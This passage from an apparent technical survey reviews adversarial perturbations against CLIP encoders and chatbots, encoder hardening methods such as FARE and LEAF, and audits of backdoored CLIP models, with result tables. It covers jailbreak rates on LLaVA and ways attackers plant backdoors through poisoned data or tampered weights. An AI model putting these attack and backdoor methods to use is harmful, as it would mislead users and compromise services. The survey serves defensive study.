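| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
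| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Current chatbots therefore remain vulnerable to adversarial images made without access to the chatbots' models. Newer models were not consistently more robust. The GPT-5.6 models resisted all three attacks better than GPT-5.5 did, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In these tests, the original M-Attack's success rate ranged from 22% on GPT-5.4 to 54% on Claude Opus 4.8, after exceeding 90% in 2025. This drop does not prove that chatbots have become harder to fool, because the surrogates, the images and possibly the success threshold differed. The choice of method clearly matters, since COA and AnyAttack, using the same surrogates and budget, succeeded in less than 1% of cases on every closed model. Those low rates also show that the judge seldom found a match by coincidence.

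Two of the five surrogates are not CLIP encoders, so the results do not show how much of the transfer is due to CLIP. The measure of success is also fairly loose, because a description can pass if it shares the target's main subject. An attacker who wants a chatbot to give a particular false answer needs more control.

Filtering the image before the chatbot receives it gave partial protection. Averaged over six closed models, IAU-FOA succeeded in 85.5% of cases without a filter, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. DISCO, a trained network that removes perturbations, lowered the rate to 58.7%. These tests used only 100 image pairs, which seem to have been easier than average. On the full 1,000 pairs, the unfiltered rate for the same six models was 75.0%, and the rates for the two earlier attacks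 were also about ten points lower than on the 100 pairs.

### Use outside research

All the attacks in this section were experiments by researchers. In the hub study, Zhang and colleagues name spam, product promotion and misinformation as possible motives, and note that music platforms constantly fight attempts to manipulate what they play. But they describe no case of someone using an adversarial hub against a real service.

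Even if no cases had been published, that would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. A user who gets an irrelevant search result or a wrong description of a photograph will probably blame an ordinary error, because the altered image looks normal. The operator could learn more only by keeping the file and examining it, and might not publish the findings. Universal hubs are easier to notice, but only if the operator scans for them.

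Attackers may also have little reason to use perturbations, since simpler methods may work well enough. Someone who wants to promote a product can write a misleading title or put readable text in the picture. Neither requires knowledge of the encoder, and readable text may survive compression better than a perturbation. Perturbation attacks could therefore be rare even if the services are vulnerable to them.

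## Experiments that replace the encoder with a hardened one

The company that runs a service can replace its encoder with a hardened one. Hardening is done by adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on perturbed inputs so that its output changes less under attack. If a hardened copy of CLIP gives ordinary inputs nearly the same embeddings as the original does, a developer can swap it in without changing the rest of the system.

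The swap also works as an experiment. Researchers keep the language model or image generator fixed, replace the encoder, and attack both versions of the system. Any difference in the results must come from the encoder. Let c be the original system's score on clean inputs, a its score under attack, and h the score under attack with the hardened encoder. The swap then undoes this share of the damage:

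$$R=\frac{h-a}{c-a}$$

R is 1 if the hardened system does as well under attack as the original did on clean inputs, and 0 if replacing the encoder made no difference. The comparison is fair only if the attacker prepares new perturbations against the hardened encoder. The main tests of FARE and LEAF, two methods for hardening CLIP, meet this condition.

### Three training objectives

The oldest of the three methods, TeCoA, dates from 2023. It trains CLIP's image encoder θ to keep giving perturbed ImageNet photographs the right label. Let $t_k$ be the embedding of "A photo of a" followed by the name of class k, and let $s_k(x)=\cos(\theta(x),t_k)$. For images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, TeCoA solves

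$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{s_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x_i+\delta)}}$$

The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the perturbation that makes the right label least probable. The outer minimum adjusts the encoder's weights so that this perturbation does less harm. In practice, the program runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each image in a batch, then updates the weights once.

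FARE, from *Robust CLIP*, uses neither labels nor captions. It keeps a frozen copy θ₀ of the original encoder and trains the new one to reproduce the original embedding of the clean image, even when its own input contains a perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\theta(x_i+\delta)-\theta_0(x_i)\big\|^2$$

LEAF, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed, applies the same idea to the text encoder τ. Here N(x) is the set of texts that differ from x by one character and contain no new English words:

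$$\min_{\tau}\;\sum_i\;\max_{x'\in N(x_i)}\;\big\|\tau(x')-\tau_0(x_i)\big\|^2$$

An attack used in training has to be fast because it runs on every batch. The thorough search that Abad Rocamora and colleagues use for testing took 118 seconds per batch of 128 texts, while their fast method took 3.2 seconds. Training with the fast method protected a small encoder almost as well. The encoder correctly classified 59.8% of attacked news texts, compared with 60.2% after training with the thorough search.

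The ban on new words mattered in training as well as in testing. LEAF lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5% without the ban, but only to 72.6% with it. Changing the text encoder can affect image classification because the class names pass through that encoder. Training without the ban teaches the encoder to treat "bear" and "beer" as the same word, which would explain why the embeddings of different class names moved closer together.

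### Why the rest of the system needs no retraining

A language model connected to CLIP has learned to interpret CLIP's particular vectors. According to *Robust CLIP*, TeCoA can change these vectors in two ways that its objective does not penalise. The objective uses only the texts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an image's similarity to any other text may shift. It also uses only the cosine, so the embedding can become much longer or shorter. Classification and search ignore that length, but many vision-language models use the embedding without normalising it. A developer could correct for the change in length by retraining the layer that connects the two models, but could not fix the distorted similarities as easily.

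FARE avoids both problems because the unperturbed image, δ = 0, is one of the inputs over which it takes the maximum. A small loss therefore means that the new encoder also stays close to the original on clean images. A theorem in the same paper extends this to similarity scores. For any text embedding t,

$$\big|\cos(\theta(x),t)-\cos(\theta_0(x),t)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|\theta(x)-\theta_0(x)\|}{\|\theta_0(x)\|}$$

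The guarantee is weak for close decisions. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.31 with one caption and 0.27 with another. Each score can change by up to twice the ratio of the embedding's drift to its length, so the first caption is guaranteed to stay ahead only if the drift is below 1% of the embedding's length.

By the same reasoning, a LEAF encoder can replace the original in search, which uses the text embedding that LEAF's objective preserves. The replacement is less certain to work in Stable Diffusion, because it receives all 77 rows of the text representation and the objective covers only the single embedding. Only an experiment can show whether the other rows stay close to the original.

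### FARE in vision-language chat models

The first large swap experiment, from 2024, used LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two chat models with a frozen CLIP image encoder. The FARE paper fine-tuned CLIP for two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. It then put the new encoder into both chat models, changed nothing else, and attacked each complete model with full access to its weights.

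The table gives CIDEr scores for LLaVA's captions and percentage scores for its answers to questions about pictures. CIDEr measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions written by people, and it can exceed 100. The first column gives the budget used in fine-tuning, and the other budgets are those of the attack.

| Encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: 2/255 | Captions: 4/255 | Answers: clean | Answers: 2/255 | Answers: 4/255 |
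|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

With the original encoder, a change of 2/255 per colour value made LLaVA almost useless. The stronger FARE encoder undid 48% of the damage to captions and 53% of the damage to answers at that attack size, but only 34% and 41% at 4/255. FARE outperforms TeCoA mainly on clean images. Under attack the two are close, and TeCoA is slightly ahead on answers when both are trained at 4/255.

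The hardened encoders were much better at stopping targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the output, than attacks that only spoil it. The targeted attacks tried to make LLaVA's output contain an exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks or a link to a website, and ran 10,000 search steps for each combination of 25 images and six sentences. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and three succeeded with the weaker FARE encoder. None succeeded with the stronger one, which makes a true success rate above about 2% unlikely for this attack. The attack was much less successful with only 500 steps, so a test that stopped there would have exaggerated the robustness of every encoder.

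Perturbations made using only the original CLIP had almost no effect on a model with a hardened encoder. The researchers perturbed images to attack OpenFlamingo with the original encoder, then gave them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score was 25.5 with the original encoder but 115.9 with the weaker FARE encoder, about the same as for clean images. This protection depends on the attacker using the wrong surrogate. The hardened encoders are also public, so an attacker who suspects that a service uses one can download it and use it to prepare the perturbation.

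The paper also tests jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 such requests when the image was unperturbed and 24 when it had a perturbation of up to 16/255. With FARE, the number rose only from 13 to 15. But it reached 23 with FARE at 64/255, and the researchers caution that their attack may be too weak to measure robustness. Hardening the image encoder also cannot make the language model refuse a request, as shown by the 13 that succeeded with FARE without a perturbation.

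The two chat models are old by 2026 standards. Many of their successors, such as Qwen2.5-VL, no longer use a frozen public CLIP, so a hardened CLIP would produce vectors that the successors' language models cannot use. *Robust CLIP* suggests applying FARE to the chat model's own encoder after training. This should work in principle, because the objective requires only a frozen copy of the model's encoder, but the paper does not test it.

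### Sim-CLIP

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replace the squared distance in FARE with the cosine. They argue that Euclidean distances become uninformative in spaces with many dimensions, and that the angle between two embeddings captures meaning better. Their training compares the clean and perturbed embeddings that the same network produces:

$$L=-\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\,\text{sg}(\theta(x))\big)+\cos\big(\theta(x),\,\text{sg}(\theta(x+\delta))\big)\Big]$$

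The symbol sg means that the program treats the vector as a constant when it computes gradients. The researchers use it to prevent the network from satisfying the objective by giving every image the same embedding.

Unlike FARE's objective, Sim-CLIP's objective contains no copy of the original encoder, so it does not penalise clean embeddings for drifting from the ones the language model was trained on. Like TeCoA's, it also does not depend on their length. Only the starting weights and the short training keep the new encoder close to the original. This was evidently enough for LLaVA, which had a caption score on clean COCO images of 122.3 with Sim-CLIP trained at 4/255 and 121.9 with the original encoder.

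Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored 90.3 with Sim-CLIP, 83.5 with FARE and 75.6 with TeCoA, all trained at 4/255. However, the attack seems to have been much weaker than the one in *Robust CLIP*. At 2/255, Hossain and Imteaj report 105.2 for LLaVA with the weaker FARE encoder, whereas *Robust CLIP*, which introduced FARE, reports 53.6 for the same combination on the same kind of task. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, and Sim-CLIP's seven-point lead over FARE might shrink or disappear under the stronger attack. In the targeted test, the weaker version of Sim-CLIP failed in one of 100 attempts and that of FARE in three, a difference too small to show which is more robust.

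### Training against several descriptions

TeCoA's perturbations reduce an image's similarity to one standard sentence, such as "A photo of a platypus". Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found that this often does not reduce the image's similarity to other descriptions. For six animal classes, every perturbed image became less similar to the standard sentence. But only 64.8% became less similar to descriptions from a language model ("looks like a beaver with a duck's bill"), and only 28.6% did when the comparison also used separate parts of the image. Some images became more similar to the language model's descriptions.

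Their semantic-ensemble attack therefore lowers the average similarity to several descriptions $t_y^{(1)},\dots,t_y^{(K)}$ of the right class y:

$$\min_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon}\;\frac1K\sum_{m=1}^{K}\cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\,t_y^{(m)}\big)$$

A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter keeps the five whose embeddings are closest to the class name's. The researchers use the attack to make training images for a new hardened encoder, SAFT. They report scores for TeCoA and FARE under standard attacks but not under this one, so the attack is not evidence that those encoders are broken.

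The comparison used a smaller CLIP model than the chat experiments. All methods were trained on Tiny-ImageNet, most with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy on 15 other datasets.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned on clean images | 52.7% | 6.6% | not given |
| TeCoA | 43.1% | 26.0% | 2.3% |
| FARE | 58.7% | 17.9% | not given |
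| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% | 7.1% |
| SAFT | 55.3% | 35.4% | 8.7% |

SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, a 2024 method, so the difference between the last two rows measures what the descriptions add. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, that difference shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.2. When the researchers trained on ImageNet instead, SAFT averaged 30.8% under attack, slightly below TeCoA's 31.3%, but its clean accuracy was almost ten points higher.

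It is also unclear whether SAFT improves because it uses several descriptions. On four datasets, its average accuracy under attack was 50.3% with one description, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. With three, four, seven, nine or ten, it was below the 47.1% that TGA-ZSR reached on the same datasets. Zhang and colleagues chose five from these results, which favours their method in the main comparison.

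With the larger CLIP model that LLaVA uses, SAFT averaged 53.5% under attack and FARE averaged 43.5%. But three of the 15 scores printed for SAFT under attack are identical to its clean scores, which looks like a copying error.

### Hardening the image encoder, the text encoder or both

FARE and LEAF each train one encoder separately, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues could combine them freely. They tested all four combinations on two tasks. ImageNet photographs came with perturbations of up to 2/255. AG-News is a collection of news texts that the model has to sort by topic, and here the attacker could edit one character. CLIP sorts the texts by comparing each one with a picture for every topic, so both encoders take part in both tasks. These are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14:

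| Hardened encoder | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | AG-News: clean | AG-News: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each hardened encoder protected only its own input, so hardening the image encoder did not help against edited texts, nor did hardening the text encoder help against perturbed images. Two larger OpenCLIP models showed the same pattern. This is expected, because an edited text enters the system through the text encoder, and the image encoder cannot correct it. Hardening only the image encoder of a photo search engine therefore leaves typed queries as vulnerable as before.

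Accuracy on attacked texts is less impressive for other datasets. On SST-2 film reviews, editing one character reduced the original model's accuracy from 71.2% to 6.8%, and the hardened encoders raised it to 23.2%. On Yelp reviews, the hardened encoders reached 43.8%. Both hardened results are below the 50% expected from guessing whether a review is positive or negative.

Part of LEAF's benefit comes from simple exposure to misspellings. Training on random edits, without searching for harmful ones, raised accuracy on attacked AG-News texts by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 for the full method. A developer with little computing power could get about half the benefit by training on random typing errors.

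### Search with misspelt queries

For the search test, Abad Rocamora and colleagues took 1,000 MS-COCO captions as queries and edited one or two characters in each, without creating new English words. The edits moved each query closer to an unrelated sentence. The table gives Recall@1 for the right image, with both encoders either original or hardened.

| Model | Clean: original | Clean: hardened | One edit: original | One edit: hardened | Two edits: original | Two edits: hardened |
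|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.11% | 48.71% | 37.31% | 45.06% | 30.66% | 40.22% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 58.64% | 56.80% | 47.81% | 52.97% | 39.26% | 49.31% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 60.64% | 55.98% | 47.93% | 52.30% | 37.51% | 48.71% |

With two edits, the hardened encoders undid about half of the damage in all three models. The attack targeted an unrelated sentence rather than directly targeting the rank of the right image, so another attack might do more harm to both versions.

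The loss of recall on clean queries varied more between models than the gain on attacked ones. It was 0.4 percentage points for ViT-L/14 and 4.7 for ViT-g/14. Judged only by average recall, a search engine would gain from the hardened ViT-L/14 if more than about 4% of its queries contained two such hostile edits. The threshold is 15% for ViT-H/14 and 29% for ViT-g/14. Few search engines are likely to face that many attacks, but hardening might also help with ordinary typing errors, which are more common.

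### Stable Diffusion and SDXL

Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated the prompt attack used on unmodified generators after replacing the single text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and both text encoders of SDXL with hardened ones. They left the rest of each generator unchanged and searched for new edits. They scored each generated picture by its CLIPScore with the original MS-COCO caption.

| Edits | Stable Diffusion 1.5: original | Stable Diffusion 1.5: hardened | SDXL: original | SDXL: hardened |
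|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

The generators worked almost as well on clean prompts as before, so the rows of the text representation that LEAF's objective omits had not drifted far enough to do much harm. Replacing the encoders undid 34% of the damage from two character edits in SDXL and 27% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For SDXL, three edits against the hardened encoders did as much harm as two against the originals, so an attacker has to change roughly one more character to get the same effect. With the hardened encoders, SDXL no longer drew an entirely different picture for any of the first five captions after two edits, though it made errors such as drawing the wrong number of objects.

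Hardening the encoder protects the embedding much better than it protects the images. With two edits to the prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the hardened encoder raised the similarity between the original and altered prompts' embeddings from 0.33 to 0.73, but it restored only about a quarter of the image score lost to the edits. One possible reason is that training protected the single embedding, while the generator uses the whole 77-row matrix. Another is that some edits destroy information that no encoder could restore. Applying LEAF's objective to all 77 rows could help distinguish between these explanations.

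Results on Flickr30k captions were weaker. With one edit, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly lower with the hardened encoder (30.4) than with the original (30.7), and with two edits the swap undid only 13% of the damage. SDXL gained more: with two edits, the swap undid 28% of the damage.

On MS-COCO, hardening also reduced how often the safety filter of Stable Diffusion 1.5 flagged pictures. After two edits, the filter flagged 0.6% of pictures with the LEAF encoder, compared with 2.2% with the original. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to avoid explicit content, the filter flagged 1.1%.

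In FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5, a LEAF encoder would protect the CLIP part of the prompt representation but leave T5 unchanged. Nothing in LEAF's objective is specific to CLIP, so developers could adapt it to T5 or to a language model by comparing token vectors. But inserting or deleting a character can change the number of tokens, so they would first have to decide which vectors to compare.

### What hardening costs on clean inputs

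The losses on clean search queries and prompts were small, but image classification shows that they depend strongly on the kind of image. *Robust CLIP* compares the encoders on 13 datasets that played no part in the fine-tuning:

| Encoder | Average, clean | Average, 2/255 | Average, 4/255 | Satellite images, clean | Car models, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 77.9% |
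| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 26.1% | 50.1% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 25.4% | 70.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 22.5% | 37.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 18.3% | 63.8% |

On ImageNet, the weaker TeCoA encoder became more accurate than the original (80.2% instead of 74.9%) because its training used ImageNet's labels. But it lost 28 points on car models, which fits the argument that TeCoA distorts similarities to texts outside its training classes. FARE lost only seven points on car models.

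On satellite images, though, FARE lost most of CLIP's accuracy. It was fine-tuned to preserve the embeddings of ImageNet photographs, which mostly show objects from close up, and this evidently did not preserve the embeddings of fields and rivers seen from above. Accuracy on the same satellite dataset also fell, from 72.5% to 34.4%, when Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a larger model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, with both encoders hardened. FARE needs no labels, so a developer with satellite images could include them in the fine-tuning, which seems the obvious thing to try before giving up on the method for such data.

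The chat models also lost some of their finer abilities. With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA's score on questions about text in pictures fell by about a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6, while its score on general questions fell by only 8%. It also claimed more often to see objects that were not there. Its score on a test of this tendency (higher is better) fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with the weaker FARE encoder and 76.3 with the stronger one. Developers who choose the stronger FARE encoder over the weaker one for its complete resistance to the targeted attack therefore give up some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

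Hardening the text encoder can also weaken privacy. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, they recovered 46.4% of the words with the hardened ViT-L/14 text encoder, compared with 34.4% with the original. They present this as an advantage because it makes the encoder easier to interpret. But if a company stored embeddings of private messages made with the hardened encoder, someone who stole them could recover more of the text.

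### Larger budgets and other kinds of edit

Hardening is less effective against perturbations larger than the budget used in training. SAFT's average accuracy fell from 35.4% at 1/255, its training budget, to 8.7% at 4/255. The attacks on closed chatbots mostly used 16/255, four times the largest budget in FARE's training. In the smoothing experiments, some targeted attacks of that size succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 even with a TeCoA encoder. The finding that all targeted attacks failed at 4/255 therefore does not hold for the larger perturbations that attackers commonly use.

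Hardened text encoders lose their protection more gradually. LEAF trains with one edit per text, but it also improved accuracy on AG-News when texts had two to five edits. At four edits, the original CLIP classified almost no texts correctly, while the hardened encoder still classified some correctly.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test edits to whole words, and LEAF may offer little protection against them. LEAF trains the encoder to treat a misspelled word like the correctly spelled one, but an attacker can substitute a synonym or add a word without misspelling anything. Some substitutions preserve the meaning, so this is a real gap, although measuring it would require people to check the altered texts.

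They also did not study attacks that alter an image and its text together. This possibility matters most for filters that compare the two, since someone who uploads a captioned picture controls both. Separate hardening does offer some protection. If u and v are the original image and text embeddings, scaled to length 1, and u′ and v′ are the attacked ones, then

$$|u'\cdot v'-u\cdot v|\;\le\;\|u'-u\|+\|v'-v\|$$

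A joint attack can therefore change the score by at most the sum of the two shifts, and hardening both encoders reduces both shifts. But two small shifts together can still move an item across a threshold that neither would cross alone. The accuracies of 46.0% and 63.2% in the table of four combinations come from attacks on one input at a time, so accuracy under a joint attack could be lower.

### Filters and similarity measures

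When a filter uses CLIP to detect explicit images, missing even one can be serious. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used MS-COCO search as a stand-in for such filters and did not test an actual one. They note that Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues had already tested search-based filters against perturbed images in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025). That work also uses hardened CLIP models to measure how alike two pictures look, which requires only the image encoder.

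A developer who replaces the encoder in a filter would also have to reset the filter's threshold, which was chosen for the original encoder's scores. Search and classification do not need this step. FARE keeps the scores close to their old values but not identical, and if the hardened encoder gives explicit images slightly lower scores, the old threshold will let more of them through even without an attack. To set the new threshold, the developer would have to measure the hardened encoder's scores on known harmless and harmful images before using it in the filter.

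## Audits of tampered encoders in different uses

Hardening an encoder helps only if the developer starts from an untampered copy. An attacker who supplies the encoder, or some of its training data, can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture or an odd word in a query. Unlike a perturbation, which has to be prepared for an encoder the attacker did not choose, a backdoor is already in the weights, so it is present in every system that loads them. Whether it does harm depends on how each system uses the encoder.

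### How a backdoor gets into an encoder

According to *BackdoorIDS* (2026), an attacker can either publish a tampered encoder or plant poisoned examples on the web and wait for an honest developer to train on them. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) adds that an attacker can also alter the program logic in a published model. Someone who inspected only the weights would miss this change.

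Developers who reuse CLIP usually keep it frozen, according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026). This saves computation and preserves the encoder's abilities, but it also preserves any backdoor. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tampered with the CLIP image encoder of the chat model LLaVA-1.5. Their trigger is a faint pattern that works on any picture and changes each colour value by at most 8/255. When they added it to COCO photographs, LLaVA's captions described the attacker's chosen picture every time. With the untampered encoder, a universal perturbation of the same size produced such captions for 21% of the photographs.

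The tampered encoder was also hard to notice in normal use. On pictures without the trigger, LLaVA's benchmark scores fell by only 1.4 points on average. The backdoor worked just as well when Liu and Zhang moved the encoder from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version without tampering with it further.

### Five backdoors in several uses

Researchers who publish a backdoor usually test it only in the use they designed it for. Xiang and colleagues studied what happens when someone downloads a tampered encoder for another purpose. They reproduced five published backdoors on CLIP ViT-B/32, a small model, froze each tampered copy and tested it in several uses. They call the method Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE).

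Three of the five backdoors (BadEncoder, contrastive poisoning and BadCLIP by Liang and others) respond to a patch in an image. ToxicTextCLIP comes from poisoned training captions. An unrelated attack by Bai and others, also named BadCLIP, needs both an image trigger and a specially trained prompt.

DIFE requires five choices before each test. Take a photo search engine and a backdoor meant to turn searches for cars into searches for aircraft. The readout, the encoder output that the system uses, is the image-text score. The trigger channel is the typed query, and the target event is an aircraft photograph in first place. The evaluation population consists of the queries and the image collection. The reference condition is the same search without the trigger, which makes the result a difference:

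$$\Delta m=m_{\text{attack}}-m_{\text{reference}}$$

Some measures, such as the share of images that a classifier assigns to the attacker's class, need no reference condition.

DIFE marks a combination of backdoor and use as not testable if the trigger cannot enter the system or the system cannot produce the target event. For example, an image patch cannot enter through a typed query. A score of zero would be misleading in these cases because the attack was never tried. Of the 30 combinations, 15 were not testable. BadEncoder averages 0.67 over the three uses in which it was testable, but would average 0.33 if the other three counted as zeros.

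The table omits two uses that could not be tested for any of the five backdoors. In the first two columns of results, 1 means the classifier always chose the attacker's class. The last column gives the change in how often the target came first.

| Backdoor | Classification by caption | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval | Reranking for a text query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
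| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | not testable |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 | not testable |
| Contrastive poisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | not testable |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not testable | 0.0009 | −0.025 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | not testable |

The classification tests used CIFAR-10, where each class contains a tenth of the images. A score near 0.10 therefore means the backdoor had no effect.

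The three image backdoors succeeded almost every time in classification and almost never in retrieval. A developer who saw only the retrieval result might consider these encoders safe, but an attacker could control the output of a classifier built on the same weights.

The retrieval figure needs some caution, though. Classification by caption also uses the image-text score, so the score itself does not block these backdoors. More likely, the trigger never reached the part of the search that mattered. An ordinary query over a collection with no triggered pictures would not activate the backdoor. The paper describes a retrieval test that allows either an image or a text trigger and several measures of success, but it does not specify which combination produced 0.0001. An attacker who uploads a triggered picture to a search engine might do much better, since the same score assigns such pictures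 to the attacker's class almost every time.

### Swapping the halves of the encoder

Xiang and colleagues combined the image and text encoders of a tampered model with those of a clean one to find out which half carries the backdoor. The logic is the same as in the swaps for hardened encoders. The table gives the attack's success rate for each combination, and its results include BadTextTower, a backdoor the researchers designed themselves.

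| Backdoor | Both halves clean | Only image encoder tampered | Only text encoder tampered | Both halves tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| BadTextTower | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.9910 | 0.9910 |

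For the three image backdoors, the tampered image encoder alone produced nearly all of the effect. This was not obvious for Liang's BadCLIP, because its training uses images and texts together.

Write $a_{00}$ for the success rate with both halves clean, $a_{10}$ with only the image encoder tampered and $a_{11}$ with both tampered. The image encoder's share of the effect is then

$$\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}$$

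Xiang and colleagues assign a backdoor to one half if that half's share exceeds 0.70 and leads the next largest share by at least 0.20. They also require a total effect of at least 0.05. Without this minimum, each half would get a share of 0.5 for ToxicTextCLIP, although the total effect is only 0.0004, which is too small to divide meaningfully.

Bai's BadCLIP required a different test because it depends on a trained prompt as well as an image trigger. The attack succeeded every time with both, but only about 10% of the time with either one alone, which is no better than with neither. Its score of 1.0000 for the trained classifier seems to come from the attack's own test setting, which includes the prompt, so the score is weak evidence that the image embeddings alone carry the backdoor.

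The swaps correctly predicted where a backdoor would work in all four cases that could be assigned to one half of the encoder. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one of the four is the researchers' own attack, and for the image backdoors the swap used the same classification measure that appears in the table of uses. The only independent prediction for the image backdoors was that they would also work in a classifier trained on image embeddings, which they did.

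ToxicTextCLIP might have failed because the reproduction was weak, so Xiang and colleagues tried eight training settings and chose the one that did best in the attack's own test, where the target has to appear among the first five results. This raised the success rate in that test from 7.5% to 21.5%. In reranking, however, the trigger lowered the rate at which the target came first by 5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 before the tuning. Poisoning captions evidently does not guarantee control over queries, but because the attack still failed nearly four times out of five in its own test, it remains unclear whether a stronger version would give an attacker that control.

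### A backdoor in the text encoder

None of the five backdoors worked through a typed query. *Rickrolling the Artist*, which introduced backdoors in the text encoders of image generators in 2022, had warned that a typed query could trigger one in a search engine. Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower to measure this risk. When a query about cars contains the trigger, the text encoder treats it like a query about aircraft.

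The audit used fixed sets of candidate images, some of which showed aircraft. The table gives the increase in how often an aircraft image ranked first.

| Use | Candidates per query | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Search in COCO | 5,000 images, 250 with aircraft | 0.525 |
| Reranking in COCO | 10 images, one with aircraft | 0.890 |
| Selection from CIFAR-10 images | 10 images, two with aircraft | 0.616 |
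| Selection from generated images | 6 images, one with an aircraft | 0.752 |

In the COCO search, aircraft never appeared in the top five results without the trigger and always did with it. For one query, the trigger moved the highest-ranked aircraft image from 886th place to first.

The last row concerns a common way to improve a generator's output, which is to make several pictures and use CLIP to select the best. Xiang and colleagues generated the pictures in advance with an untampered Stable Diffusion. A clean CLIP selected the aircraft in 24.8% of cases, and the tampered one, given the trigger, selected it every time. A user would therefore receive the attacker's picture even with an untampered generator.

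BadTextTower's success rate was 0.0017 in a system that uses only image embeddings. The audit's main table marks this use as not testable because a text trigger cannot enter such a system, so the figure is best read as a check that the image encoder still works normally. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the tampering.

The researchers ran the image backdoors through the same text-driven tests and report zero change in COCO search and reranking. These attacks define no text trigger, so under DIFE's rule the combinations should count as not testable. The zero results therefore do not show that the image backdoors are harmless in search.

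All of these results come from one small CLIP model, and most of the controlled tests use CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are much easier to tell apart than the contents of a real collection. Xiang and colleagues varied the trigger and the class it replaces, with almost no effect on success, but the target was always an aircraft. They also included the target in every set of candidates. A tampered encoder can only promote items that are in the collection, so the increases in a real system would depend on what it contains and on its users' queries.

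### Chat models need more than the right class

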